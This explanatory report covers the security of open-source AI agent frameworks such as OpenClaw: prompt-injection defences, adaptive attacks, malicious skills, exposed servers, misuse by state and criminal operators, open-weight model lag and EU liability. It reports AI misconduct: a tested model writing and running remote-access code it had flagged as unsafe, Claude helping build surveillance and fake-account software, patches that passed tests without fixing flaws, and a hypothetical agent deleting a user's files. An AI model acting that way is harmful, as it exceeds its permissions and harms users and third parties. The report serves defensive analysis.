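| **None** | 58% | 69% |
| **Marking untrusted text** | 42% | 73% |
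| **Repeating the user's request after each result** | 28% | 86% |
| **A separate program that detects injections** | 8% | 41% |
| **Choosing the necessary tools before reading anything** | 7% | 73% |

Marking the text, the defence that needs the fewest resources, stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The detector stopped most of them but also interrupted so much legitimate work that the agent finished far fewer tasks. Choosing the agent's tools in advance did well on both stopping attacks and finishing tasks. For example, an agent without a tool for sending money can't be tricked into sending any. This defence can't help when the task itself needs the dangerous tool.

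These attacks were fixed in advance, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Xu and Chen describe attackers using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to find stronger injections automatically. A low attack success rate on a benchmark is therefore evidence about known attacks, and an attacker determined to get a particular person's data may succeed more often.

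### Exposed servers and software flaws

Some attacks work without fooling the model. The Gateway is a server, and in early 2026 many people left it open to the internet. VentureBeat reported that by default it accepted connections from any network and required no password for connections from the same machine. Owners often placed another program in front of it to relay web traffic, which made outside connections appear local and let them in without a password too.

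Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, warned that outsiders could read the complete configuration of a badly set up installation, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The configuration can include the keys to every service the agent uses. An attacker with those keys can use the services directly, even after the server is closed, until the owner replaces the keys. O'Reilly later joined the project to work on its security, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

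OpenClaw has since changed much of this. An ordinary installation now accepts connections only from the same machine unless the owner sets up a login. The version 2.0 installer stops before making any changes if they would leave the server unprotected. Container images, a documented exception, still accept outside connections by default, so their owners have to add the login themselves.

Restricting connections to the local machine also has a weakness, because the user's web browser runs on that machine and executes code from every page the user visits. OpenClaw fixed a flaw at the end of January 2026 that let an attacker take over an installation after its user clicked a single link. Wang and colleagues cite a later finding by the company Oasis Security that a malicious page could take over a local agent during ordinary browsing, without a click or a browser extension.

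Other flaws matter only once the model is misbehaving. OpenClaw lets an agent change some of its own settings and had a handwritten list of those it couldn't change. New versions introduced sensitive settings that nobody added to the list, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. A planted instruction could therefore make a lasting change to how the agent runs commands or forwards its credentials. A list of permitted changes would have been safer, because the agent couldn't have changed any setting missing from the list, even a harmless one.

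More recent flaws seem less serious. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, in an audit that ended in September 2026. Several came from permissions that didn't carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next, or that a running task kept after the owner had withdrawn them. The project has released fixes for every flaw that needed one.

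Moltbook had a much simpler flaw, which researchers at the security company Wiz found in early February 2026. Anyone could read and change its entire database, which held 1.5 million login tokens for agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, a few of which contained keys for other services. Moltbook closed the database within hours of hearing from Wiz. Until then, an attacker could have put prompt injections into posts that thousands of agents were about to read, and even a perfectly configured Gateway would not have protected OpenClaw users.

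### Malicious skills

A skill is an unusually convenient way to attack an agent because the user installs it willingly, the agent treats its text as instructions, and any script inside it runs with the agent's access. ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry for sharing skills, did not moderate uploads in its early months, according to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*.

Three scans from early 2026 counted different things, though they are often cited as measuring the same problem. The security company Koi looked for malicious skills on ClawHub. Snyk scanned ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh, for security flaws of any kind, then had people check for malicious skills. Cisco's figure, which Wang and colleagues cite, covers public agent skills with at least one vulnerability.

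| Scan | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Koi** | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (12%) |
| **Snyk** | 3,984 | Skills with any security flaw | 1,467 (37%) |
| **Snyk** | 3,984 | Malicious skills confirmed by people | 76 (2%) |
| **Cisco** | About 31,000 | Skills with at least one vulnerability | 26% |

Most of the quarter of skills that Cisco flagged probably have honest authors who made mistakes such as storing a password carelessly, so Cisco's figure doesn't show how many skills are malicious. The gap between Koi's 12% and Snyk's 2% is harder to explain. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills it identified to one campaign, so a scan's result depends heavily on whether it took place before or after the registry removed that campaign's uploads, and on how many skills from elsewhere were in the sample. None of these figures gives the chance that a user will install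 a bad skill, because people don't choose skills at random.

In February 2026 OpenClaw began sending every skill on ClawHub to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware. ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal judges malicious, puts warnings on suspicious ones, and rechecks published skills daily. This should catch known malware and copies of it, but it is less suited to skills whose harmful part is written in plain English. OpenClaw acknowledged at the time that the scans wouldn't catch everything.

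Malicious skills continued to get through. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported several in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, including two that installed programs that steal passwords and other data from Macs. ClawHub also has its own scanner, ClawScan, which examines a skill's files and metadata without running it, according to a result for one skill (ClawHub, *Audit OpenClaw Security*, 2026). ClawScan can therefore miss anything the skill downloads later.

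The scanners also flag harmless skills. In the blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw reported that it had closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in a month. About 460 were appeals from developers whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. The post doesn't give the number of correct warnings, so the share of false ones is unknown. But hundreds of false warnings a month are enough to make users ignore them, and maintainers spend time on appeals that they could spend on real malware.

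### What each defence can and can't stop

A sandbox limits what a program can reach after an attacker takes control of it. OpenClaw's standard container has no network connection, can't alter its own system files and runs without administrator rights, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. A malicious script inside it can't read the passwords saved in Sam's browser, but the container doesn't protect the accounts Sam has connected. A sandbox may not cover every tool either. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, while its file tools and MCP servers run outside the sandbox.

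Some people run the agent on a rented machine that is deleted after each task. This removes any malware on the machine, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email. Sophos went further and called OpenClaw a research project that is safe only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. That is sensible advice for a first trial, but an agent without access to sensitive data can't manage someone's email.

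Those accounts are safer if each agent has only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. An agent that summarises the news doesn't need access to the mailbox, and one that sorts the mailbox may not need to send anything. One Gateway can run several agents, so Sam can use one to read the web and another to handle private files. This keeps the attacker's text out of the context that contains the private files.

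Nvidia's NemoClaw applies the principle to network connections. It lets the agent contact a short list of destinations and asks the operator about any others, according to Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). The standard list includes GitHub and Telegram, where anyone can open an account and receive files, so the restriction makes theft harder but still possible. A stricter list would be safer but would block more of the tasks people want done.

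Approval prompts let a person decide whether an agent's action goes ahead. They work well for rare and obvious actions, such as a payment to an unknown account, but badly when there are dozens a day or the person can't see what they are approving. OpenClaw's security documentation describes approvals as "guardrails for operator intent" and recommends sandboxing and separate machines for strong boundaries. It also warns that an approval can't account for everything a command might load once it starts. According to TechSpot, in version 2.0 a one-time approval for an automation expires if the automation's behaviour changes, so an attacker can't get a harmless job approved and then alter it.

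Passwords and keys need separate treatment, because a model can repeat anything in its context. OpenClaw 2.0 hides credentials when it asks for them, so they don't enter the chat history or the model's context, and it can fetch them from the password manager 1Password. Its cloud workers, temporary machines for coding tasks, receive credentials that expire after ten minutes and never hold the user's permanent keys. This prevents an attacker from stealing a password and using it for months, but the agent can still misuse an account while connected to it, for example by sending a harmful email from Sam's account without ever seeing the password.

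A digital signature on a skill would show who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. That would stop an attacker from impersonating a well-known author or tampering with a skill on its way to the user. OpenClaw 2.0 provides some of this information by showing where a plugin comes from before installation. But a signature wouldn't protect users from a malicious author, a stolen signing key, or a skill that fetches new instructions from a website each time it runs.

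The most thorough defence separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and fills in the values the plan needs. If Sam asks the agent to move the call to the time Priya suggests, the plan is to find Priya's latest email, extract a time, and move the call to that time. A planted instruction to forward the mailbox has no effect, because the plan has no such step and the model that reads the instruction has no tools to carry it out. The harness also tracks where each value came from, and can refuse to send private data to an address from an untrusted email.

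*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called CaMeL. It completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same agent without protection. The seven-point drop is modest, but the guarantee is narrower than it sounds. An attacker can still supply a wrong value, such as a false meeting time, and the system will use it when carrying out the plan. The method also works poorly for some requests. If Sam writes "deal with whatever is in my inbox", the system can't write the plan before reading the email. OpenClaw ordinarily decides on each step after reading the last result, which makes it both flexible and vulnerable.

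### The sandbox that is off by default

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, left the sandbox off by default, TechSpot reported. OpenClaw's documentation discloses this, and companies that want stricter settings have to turn them on. An archived copy of the documentation page from September 9 describes the same default, and the changes listed at the top of *v2026.10.1*, the October release, don't include a new default.

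The project defends the choice in its documentation, which describes OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator and calls running that person's commands without approval "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". A practical argument for the choice is that many people install OpenClaw so that it can use their files and programs, and a container would hide most of them. Users would run into repeated unexplained failures, and some would turn the sandbox off permanently. The sandbox also wouldn't have prevented the theft of email.

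The argument doesn't address prompt injection, which depends on what the agent reads rather than whom the user trusts. Even an agent with a single trustworthy owner reads email and web pages from strangers. With the default settings, a successful injection can run any command the owner could, without asking the owner for approval. A better starting point would be to sandbox tasks that involve outside text and allow full access for the rest, although it is difficult to separate those tasks in a general-purpose agent.

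The same dispute came up over *Agents of Chaos*. Steinberger complained in his blog post that the researchers had run OpenClaw in "sudo mode", with administrator rights, guardrails disabled, broad shell access and no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get out of the box. He is right that administrator rights and disabled guardrails aren't standard, but the standard setup does allow unrestricted shell commands and has no sandbox, according to his own project's documentation.

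Anthropic also leaves Claude Code's sandbox for the user to turn on, but Claude Code's shell commands normally go through a permission check, even inside the sandbox. Users who keep the default settings therefore have some protection, while OpenClaw's defaults include neither a sandbox nor a permission check.

### Whether openness makes agents safer

Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, which helps attackers but also lets other people find and fix flaws. The security company AISLE used its own AI system to find 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities that OpenClaw had disclosed at that point, one of them critical, and worked on the fixes. Nvidia, Microsoft, Tencent and OpenAI have contributed people or tools. OpenAI's help included the programme under which Trail of Bits carried out its audit. A small closed-source product would struggle to get this much outside scrutiny for free.

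The scrutiny comes with an enormous amount of noise. OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026, or about 12 a day:

| | All reports | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Published as real** | 535 | 14 |
| **Closed as invalid** | 746 | 95 |
| **Total received** | 1,309 | 109 |

The more alarming a report sounded, the less likely it was to be valid, and 87% of the critical ones were invalid. Typical invalid reports objected to an agent running commands, or to someone being able to log in with a password they already had. Steinberger compared the problem to the one faced by curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers stopped paying for bug reports in January after receiving a large number written by AI.

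OpenClaw decides which reports are valid using SECURITY.md, a file that defines the project's intended behaviour. This is a reasonable way to handle 12 reports a day, but it means that a complaint about a risky default counts as invalid if the default is deliberate. The 746 reports judged invalid therefore probably include some real dangers that OpenClaw has chosen to accept, along with many baseless claims.

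*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic now sends AI-written bug reports, without human review, to open-source projects that sign up for them. This may be worthwhile for projects that want to hear about flaws early, but finding flaws has become much easier than repairing them. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with AI, had produced thousands of reports and 217 fixes after seven months, according to a researcher's count cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

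AI can also write the patches, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions. Few of the patches blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking something else. Many blocked only some of the ways, or passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but the results are still relevant to projects that measure themselves by how fast they ship fixes.

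GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* concluded, after a programme that included OpenClaw, that people still have to decide what goes into the software. AI helped maintainers investigate and prioritise reports, but the maintainers made the judgements. In GitHub's August 2026 interview, OpenClaw's maintainers described rethinking which contributors to trust as they received large numbers of proposed changes. Each change could be a useful fix or an attempt to slip something harmful into software that runs on many private machines. OpenClaw now runs automatic checks on each one, and two people handle every release, a job Steinberger used to do alone.

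A fix also has to reach the user. Meta can update Muse for everyone at once because it runs on Meta's computers. An OpenClaw user has to install the new version, and someone who set up an agent in February and forgot about it may still be running a version whose flaws are now public.

Closed agents have the same kinds of weakness. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes two tests that IBM researchers ran in 2025 on proprietary agents, which had gone through stricter development and review than most open projects. The first agent repaired bugs that people reported on GitHub. An outsider could put invisible instructions in a report, and a developer who approved the report also approved them. The agent could run only approved commands, but some of those could start other programs. The testers used them to take control of the agent's container, which was connected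 to storage holding copies of code from other projects that used the service.

The second product let customers build their own agents. It ran their code in a container with no limits on outside connections and left security certificates and data from earlier sessions inside. When the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote access, it identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

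Two products are too few to show whether closed agents are safer on average. The testers also had access to the source code, though they thought a determined attacker could have succeeded without it. Counting published vulnerabilities wouldn't answer the question either, because OpenClaw publishes hundreds through its public process, whereas a company can fix its own servers without telling anyone. A fair comparison would give the same testers the same time with an open agent and a closed one, both connected to the same accounts and running the same model.

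Prompt injection is much the same problem for an OpenClaw agent as for a lab's product, since both may use the same model. Openness mainly affects ordinary software flaws, where OpenClaw has improved quickly and in public, and skills, which anyone can publish to all users through an open registry. OpenClaw's largest avoidable risk comes from its default settings, which a closed product could also have chosen.

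## Whether open frameworks help people who intend harm

AI labs have caught spies, fraudsters and propagandists using agents. Some used open-source frameworks, while others used a lab's own product or a program they wrote themselves. An open framework can save an attacker work, but it is fairly easy to replace. The lab can still block requests and close accounts when a framework calls its model, but not when the agent runs on an open-weight model that the user has downloaded.

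### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means harm that the agent's own user intends. The user is whoever directs the agent, even if somebody else owns the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a hacktivist who ran agents for a month on stolen API keys. Because the hacktivist directed the agents, this was misuse as well as theft from the owners of the keys.

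Intent separates misuse from legitimate work that looks the same. A security tester hired by a company to break into its network may run the same framework, with the same commands, as a criminal. Some cases stay unclear even after an investigation. Anthropic banned accounts that scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude had used for research on dangerous viruses, but it doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm. They broke the company's rules, but that alone doesn't make their work misuse in this sense.

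An open framework's contribution to harm is the difference between the harm someone can do with it and the harm they could do with the best substitute. Suppose Sam tells an OpenClaw agent to send Priya an insulting message every hour. OpenClaw supplies the timer and the connection to the messaging app, but Claude Code could write a short script that does the same. If Claude refuses to write the insults, it will probably refuse in either program. In this case, OpenClaw adds almost nothing to the harm Sam can do.

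### What the threat reports record

In the best-known case, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran an espionage operation on Claude Code and did not depend on an open framework. Anthropic detected the operation in September 2025 and describes it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

Later cases are more mixed. The table below adds cases from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

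| Operation | Reported by | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese state-sponsored espionage** | Anthropic | Claude Code |
| **Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations** | Anthropic | Claude Code, with the group's own skills |
| **Break-ins at European political organisations** | Anthropic | A public framework of the same kind as PentAGI |
| **Break-ins at hotel-booking and AI companies** | Anthropic | A public framework and custom workflows |
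| **Operation against two Asian technology companies** | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Hexstrike and Strix, both public |
| **Network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps** | Anthropic | The app studio's own software |
| **Romance scam** | OpenAI | ChatGPT, used by hand, and an automated chatbot |
| **About 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters** | Anthropic | A custom platform, built with Claude Code |
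| **At least 300 false news stories in Bangladesh** | Anthropic | One person's script |

PentAGI, Hexstrike and Strix are frameworks for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The hacktivist with the stolen keys used software of this kind to attack systems without their owners' permission. Working alone, the hacktivist tracked 42 organisations, broke into at least 14, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management service, including people's political opinions.

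The fraud and fake-account cases relied much less on public frameworks. On the dating apps, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's own servers ran these conversations. In Malaysia, Claude Code helped write the software, and the finished platform managed the fake accounts. An Istanbul company sold access to the platform.

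OpenClaw is only a small part of these reports. In May 2026, Google saw attackers experimenting with it alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems. Anthropic mentions it as a target for criminals.

These cases can't show what share of misuse runs on open frameworks, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and mainly sees what people do with Claude. It has a good view of Claude Code but sees almost nothing of agents that run on downloaded models, so its reports probably understate the misuse of those agents.

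A more autonomous agent doesn't always do more harm, either. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. In October 2026 OpenAI reported a Russian operation that had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated its reach Category 5, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superior. The automated Malaysian network reached only Category 2, meaning Anthropic found no sign that it had spread to real communities.

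### Where safeguards sit

Safeguards against misuse can be in the model, at the lab or in the harness. A lab trains its model to refuse harmful requests. It also monitors use with human investigators and classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of misuse. It can then block requests or ban accounts. The harness can limit the agent's tools and ask for approval before the agent acts.

Most safeguards in an open harness protect the user, not other people. An approval prompt lets the user decide whether the agent goes ahead, so it can't stop a user who wants to harass someone. Anyone who runs an open harness can also remove its limits. Meta's Muse runs on Meta's servers, so users can't switch off the system that checks its actions. OpenAI's Codex is also a first-party agent, but anyone can change its harness.

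| Arrangement | Refusals from training | Monitoring and bans | Limits in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab's agent on the lab's servers** | Remain | Remain | The lab controls them |
| **Open framework with a lab's API** | Remain | Remain | The user controls them |
| **Open framework with an open-weight model on another company's servers** | Usually remain | Depend on that company | The user controls them |
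| **Open framework with a local open-weight model** | Remain unless the user removes them | Vanish | The user controls them |

An open framework that calls Claude therefore leaves Anthropic's main safeguards in place, but they are imperfect. Claude refused some requests from the people behind the Malaysian network and an Iranian surveillance unit, but helped both with much of their software. Bans often only delay people. The person behind the Bangladeshi stories rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and one banned operator of a service for virologists was back within days. When someone uses a stolen key, their activity also appears to come from the key's owner.

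Monitoring is still useful when a ban doesn't last, because the lab can learn whom to warn. Anthropic found a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, in which a company copied a model's abilities, involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, which have stricter safeguards. This is encouraging, though the report covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

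A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the use of Claude for further development, but the platform kept working because it used a local model on the service's own premises.

The lab's only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model is its training to refuse harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who have the weights can often easily reverse this training. Even when intact, the training may work inconsistently. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a Chinese open-weight model for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it did not refuse any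 of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack as an agent.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a worse result from the non-profit SaferAI, which found that the same model refused no offensive cyber tasks. The results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's ten, contained no stated malicious purpose, which a real attacker has little reason to include.

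### The open-weight lag in cybersecurity

The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how soon people can use an ability without a lab monitoring them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated this lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. That is about twice the three months Raschka calculated for general ability, although the two estimates use different tests.

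In July, AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Epoch AI's later estimate is longer, but Epoch AI measured ability differently, so its estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

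How far GLM-5.2 trails closed models also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models that were four months older. AISI then gave it a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI couldn't tell whether it stalled because it lacked security skill or because it was poor at long tasks in general. The simulated network also had no defenders, so progress there doesn't show that the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

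The strongest closed models remain well ahead. When CAISI tested how well models turn known software flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the closed models with their labs' outer filters switched off. The public versions keep those filters, so an ordinary user could not use the full capability that CAISI measured.

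Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

If the lag stays at six to seven months, an ability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 will reach open-weight models in June or July 2027. AISI describes this period as time for defenders to prepare. It doesn't assume that open-weight developers will match every advance within that time, and it identifies Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as unusually large jumps.

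### The argument for restricting open frameworks

Restriction could mean that code-hosting sites remove a framework, that labs refuse to serve it, or that governments forbid people to publish it. The argument for any of these needs four premises:

1. Open frameworks add real ability to do harm.
2. That ability is scarce, so people who intend harm could not easily get it elsewhere.
3. Restriction would reduce their access to it.
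4. Defenders would lose less than attackers.

Specialised frameworks probably do add ability. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones more in how well they coordinate AI systems than in technical skill. A harness coordinates a model's work. The earlier comparisons showed that a specialised harness can double a model's score and that weaker models depend more on their harness. A good open framework may therefore add most to an open-weight model, whose use no lab monitors. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, so a better harness might shorten the lag.

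How much public frameworks add to the harm is unknown, because nobody has compared the same attackers with and without one. Anthropic assesses "uplift" by comparing the harm done with AI to the harm done without it, which doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The effect probably also differs between frameworks. PentAGI organises the work of breaking into systems, whereas OpenClaw mostly connects a model to chat apps, files and a timer.

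The claim that this ability is scarce is the weakest part of the argument. Two espionage groups used Claude Code, which anyone with a subscription can install. Others wrote their own harnesses, and the core loop of a harness is short enough for a model to write. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that set up a lead agent to divide work among many others. Google analysed Android malware, first identified by the security company ESET, that has its own small agent module, which calls Gemini to decide what to do next on the victim's screen.

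A ready-made framework still saves time, and some people would give up without one. The hacktivist is the most likely to have benefited in this way, but also had Claude help build a searchable database of stolen personal information, which takes more programming than a basic harness. Not having the public framework would probably have delayed the campaign without preventing it.

Restricting frameworks would do little about software already public. Anyone with a copy of OpenClaw, for example, may keep and share it under its licence. Removing an offensive framework from GitHub would take away the easiest download and might slow later improvements, which could deter casual users. A lab could also refuse requests from that framework, but this wouldn't stop people from running it with local models. It would also affect innocent users, as happened in January 2026 when Anthropic's block on outside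 harnesses led it to ban some accounts by mistake.

A rule against publishing new frameworks would be more likely to work than one aimed at frameworks already released, but it would still have to distinguish dangerous frameworks from ordinary ones. A program that reads files, runs commands and remembers its progress can repair software or attack it, depending on the instructions and the model.

### What defenders would lose

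Professional testers use open penetration-testing frameworks to find weaknesses before criminals do. These testers would obey a ban, but a criminal who already uses stolen keys has little reason to. A ban would hurt a small company more than a large one, because a small company is less able to build its own tools or pay for commercial ones.

AI has already helped defenders find serious flaws. AISLE's system found 15 of the vulnerabilities that OpenClaw has disclosed. Google's Big Sleep agent helped find a flaw that attackers were about to use, and Google stopped them. Google is also testing CodeMender, an agent that writes fixes. But AISLE and Google built these systems for themselves, so these examples don't show that defenders need open frameworks.

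Control over private data is a better reason for openness. A hospital investigating a break-in may not want to send its records to a lab, and with an open framework and a local model, it doesn't have to. A lab's filter may also block legitimate security work, since a defender often has to reproduce an attack to check that a repair works. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

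Openness can also help attackers, particularly when fixes take time to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Publishing the fixes had revealed where the flaws were. Shipping updates sooner would shorten the time users are exposed, but removing OpenClaw or PentAGI from the internet would not.

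Restricting general frameworks such as OpenClaw would almost certainly hurt ordinary users and defenders more than attackers. This is less certain for frameworks designed to break into systems, because they have fewer harmless uses and probably help attackers more. Even then, banning them broadly is hard to justify because substitutes are available.

### Restricting models instead

The same four premises make a stronger case for withholding the weights of models with dangerous abilities. A programmer can write a replacement harness in an afternoon, but the model supplies most of an agent's skill, and very few organisations can train one near the frontier. SaferAI argues that developers should not open-source dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web.

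Such a policy would depend on the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, and it couldn't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It would also take private, dependable models away from defenders. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that nobody can now confine powerful offensive abilities to well-meaning users. That is true of models already released, but open-weight models trail the labs' closed models by six to seven months. During that time, the newest abilities remain behind the labs' safeguards, and defenders with access to the closed models can use them to find and repair flaws.

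## Who is responsible for an open-source agent under the law

When an open-source agent causes a loss, the person running it will usually bear the loss or have to compensate whoever suffered it. Under European or American law, a volunteer who gives the framework away has very little responsibility, while a company that sells a product containing the same code has much more. The lab behind the model is accountable mainly to regulators.

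### One loss with four causes

Suppose Lena, a programmer in Vienna, writes an agent framework in her spare time and gives it away under the MIT licence. Sam, a freelance designer in Dublin, installs it in February 2027 and uses an API key to connect it to a new Claude model. Sam keeps Lena's default settings, which have no sandbox or approval prompts, and adds an invoice skill that a stranger published under a pseudonym. The skill tells the agent to pay anything overdue and then "clean up" the folder. The agent pays a €4,000 invoice that Sam had already paid, then deletes a folder Sam shares with Priya. The folder held Sam's client records and the only copies of Priya's family photographs.

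Legal liability is a duty to compensate someone for harm. A regulatory duty runs to a public authority, which can step in even if nobody has lost anything. Practical power is the ability to prevent the loss, whether or not any law required it. Under EU law the four people and companies come out roughly as follows:

| | Might have to pay | Answers to a regulator | Could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
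| **Lena** | Very unlikely | No | Yes, with safer defaults |
| **Anthropic** | Only if Claude was defective | Yes, as a model provider | Partly, by training Claude to check before deleting |
| **The skill's author** | Yes, if anyone can find them | Usually not | Yes, with clearer instructions |
| **Sam** | Yes, to Priya, if careless | Yes, for clients' personal data | Yes, with approvals or a backup |

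The agent isn't in the table because software is not a legal person. It owns nothing, and nobody can sue it.

Priya's best claim is against Sam. Most legal systems make people pay for damage they cause carelessly, and a court would ask whether a reasonable person would have let an agent delete files from a shared folder unsupervised. Sam could reply that the agent made the decision, but Sam chose its permissions. The supplier should have to return the second €4,000, since the law generally lets people recover money they paid by mistake. A claim against the skill's author might be stronger than either, but it is worth little if the author is known only by a username.

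### What licences and usage policies change

The MIT licence provides software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes its authors' liability for any claim or damages. This gives Lena a good defence against Sam, though many European countries don't let anyone exclude liability for deliberate harm or gross negligence. Priya never accepted the licence, so it can't take away her rights. But a volunteer who publishes general-purpose software probably owes no duty of care to a stranger whose photographs end up in a user's folder.

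A lab's terms create separate duties. Anthropic applies its usage policy to Claude Code and requires companies that include Claude Code in their products to have each user sign in with their own credentials. The user's agreement is then with Anthropic or a cloud provider, and the company can't resell the usage. Sam's API key similarly makes Sam Anthropic's customer, and Lena is not part of the contract. If Sam breaks the usage policy, Anthropic can close the account.

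That contract doesn't determine what either of them owes Priya. A usage policy can forbid Sam to use Claude for harassment, for instance, but a victim would normally have to rely on the general law.

### Product liability from December 9, 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products, expressly including software, even if they took reasonable care. It applies to products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026, because the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

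Member states have until the same day to update their national laws, according to Covington (2025), a law firm that tracks their progress. A directive doesn't normally bind private parties until a country adopts it, so if Ireland were late, Priya might have to rely on older law.

Lena is exempt, but Anthropic is not, because the directive excludes free and open-source software only when it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treat software as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. They also exclude "the mere source code of software", though this probably wouldn't protect a company that supplies a working program.

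To win against Anthropic, Priya would have to show that Claude was less safe than people are entitled to expect. It is uncertain whether she could, because Claude was following a skill that Sam had chosen to install. Under the directive, the court can order Anthropic to disclose relevant records if her claim is plausible. If the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove and she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume there was one. Anthropic could still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that Lena's harness had dropped an instruction not to delete anything.

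If Priya proved that a defect in Claude caused the loss, Anthropic couldn't pay her less because the skill or Sam's settings also contributed, since the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a third party's contribution. It does allow a reduction for the injured person's own fault, so the same settings could reduce or defeat a claim by Sam. Anthropic couldn't use its terms of service to exclude this liability to either of them.

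However, the directive covers only part of the loss. It covers Priya's photographs, which nobody used for professional purposes, but not Sam's client records. The duplicate payment is also excluded, because the directive applies to injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not to money lost in other ways. If the agent had leaked the photographs instead of deleting them, Priya would have had to rely on data-protection law. Even for the deletion, she might recover only the cost of trying to restore the files, because compensation for distress depends on national law.

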